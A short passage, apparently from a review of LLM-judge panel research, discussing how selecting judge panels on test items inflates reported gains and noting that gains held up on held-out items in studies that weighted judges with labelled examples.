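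Choosing the panel on the test items explains some of the largest gains. The gain of 0.15 is the largest of 32 comparisons, the best SLMJury jury is one of ten, and the swapped panels in the earlier inference study came from thousands of candidates. All of these gains would probably shrink on new items. The gains in the study by Zhu and colleagues and in the counselling study remained on items not used to choose or weight the judges, so selection cannot explain every gain. Both studies used labelled examples to weight the judges, whereas most of the panels that gained little weighted all judges equally.
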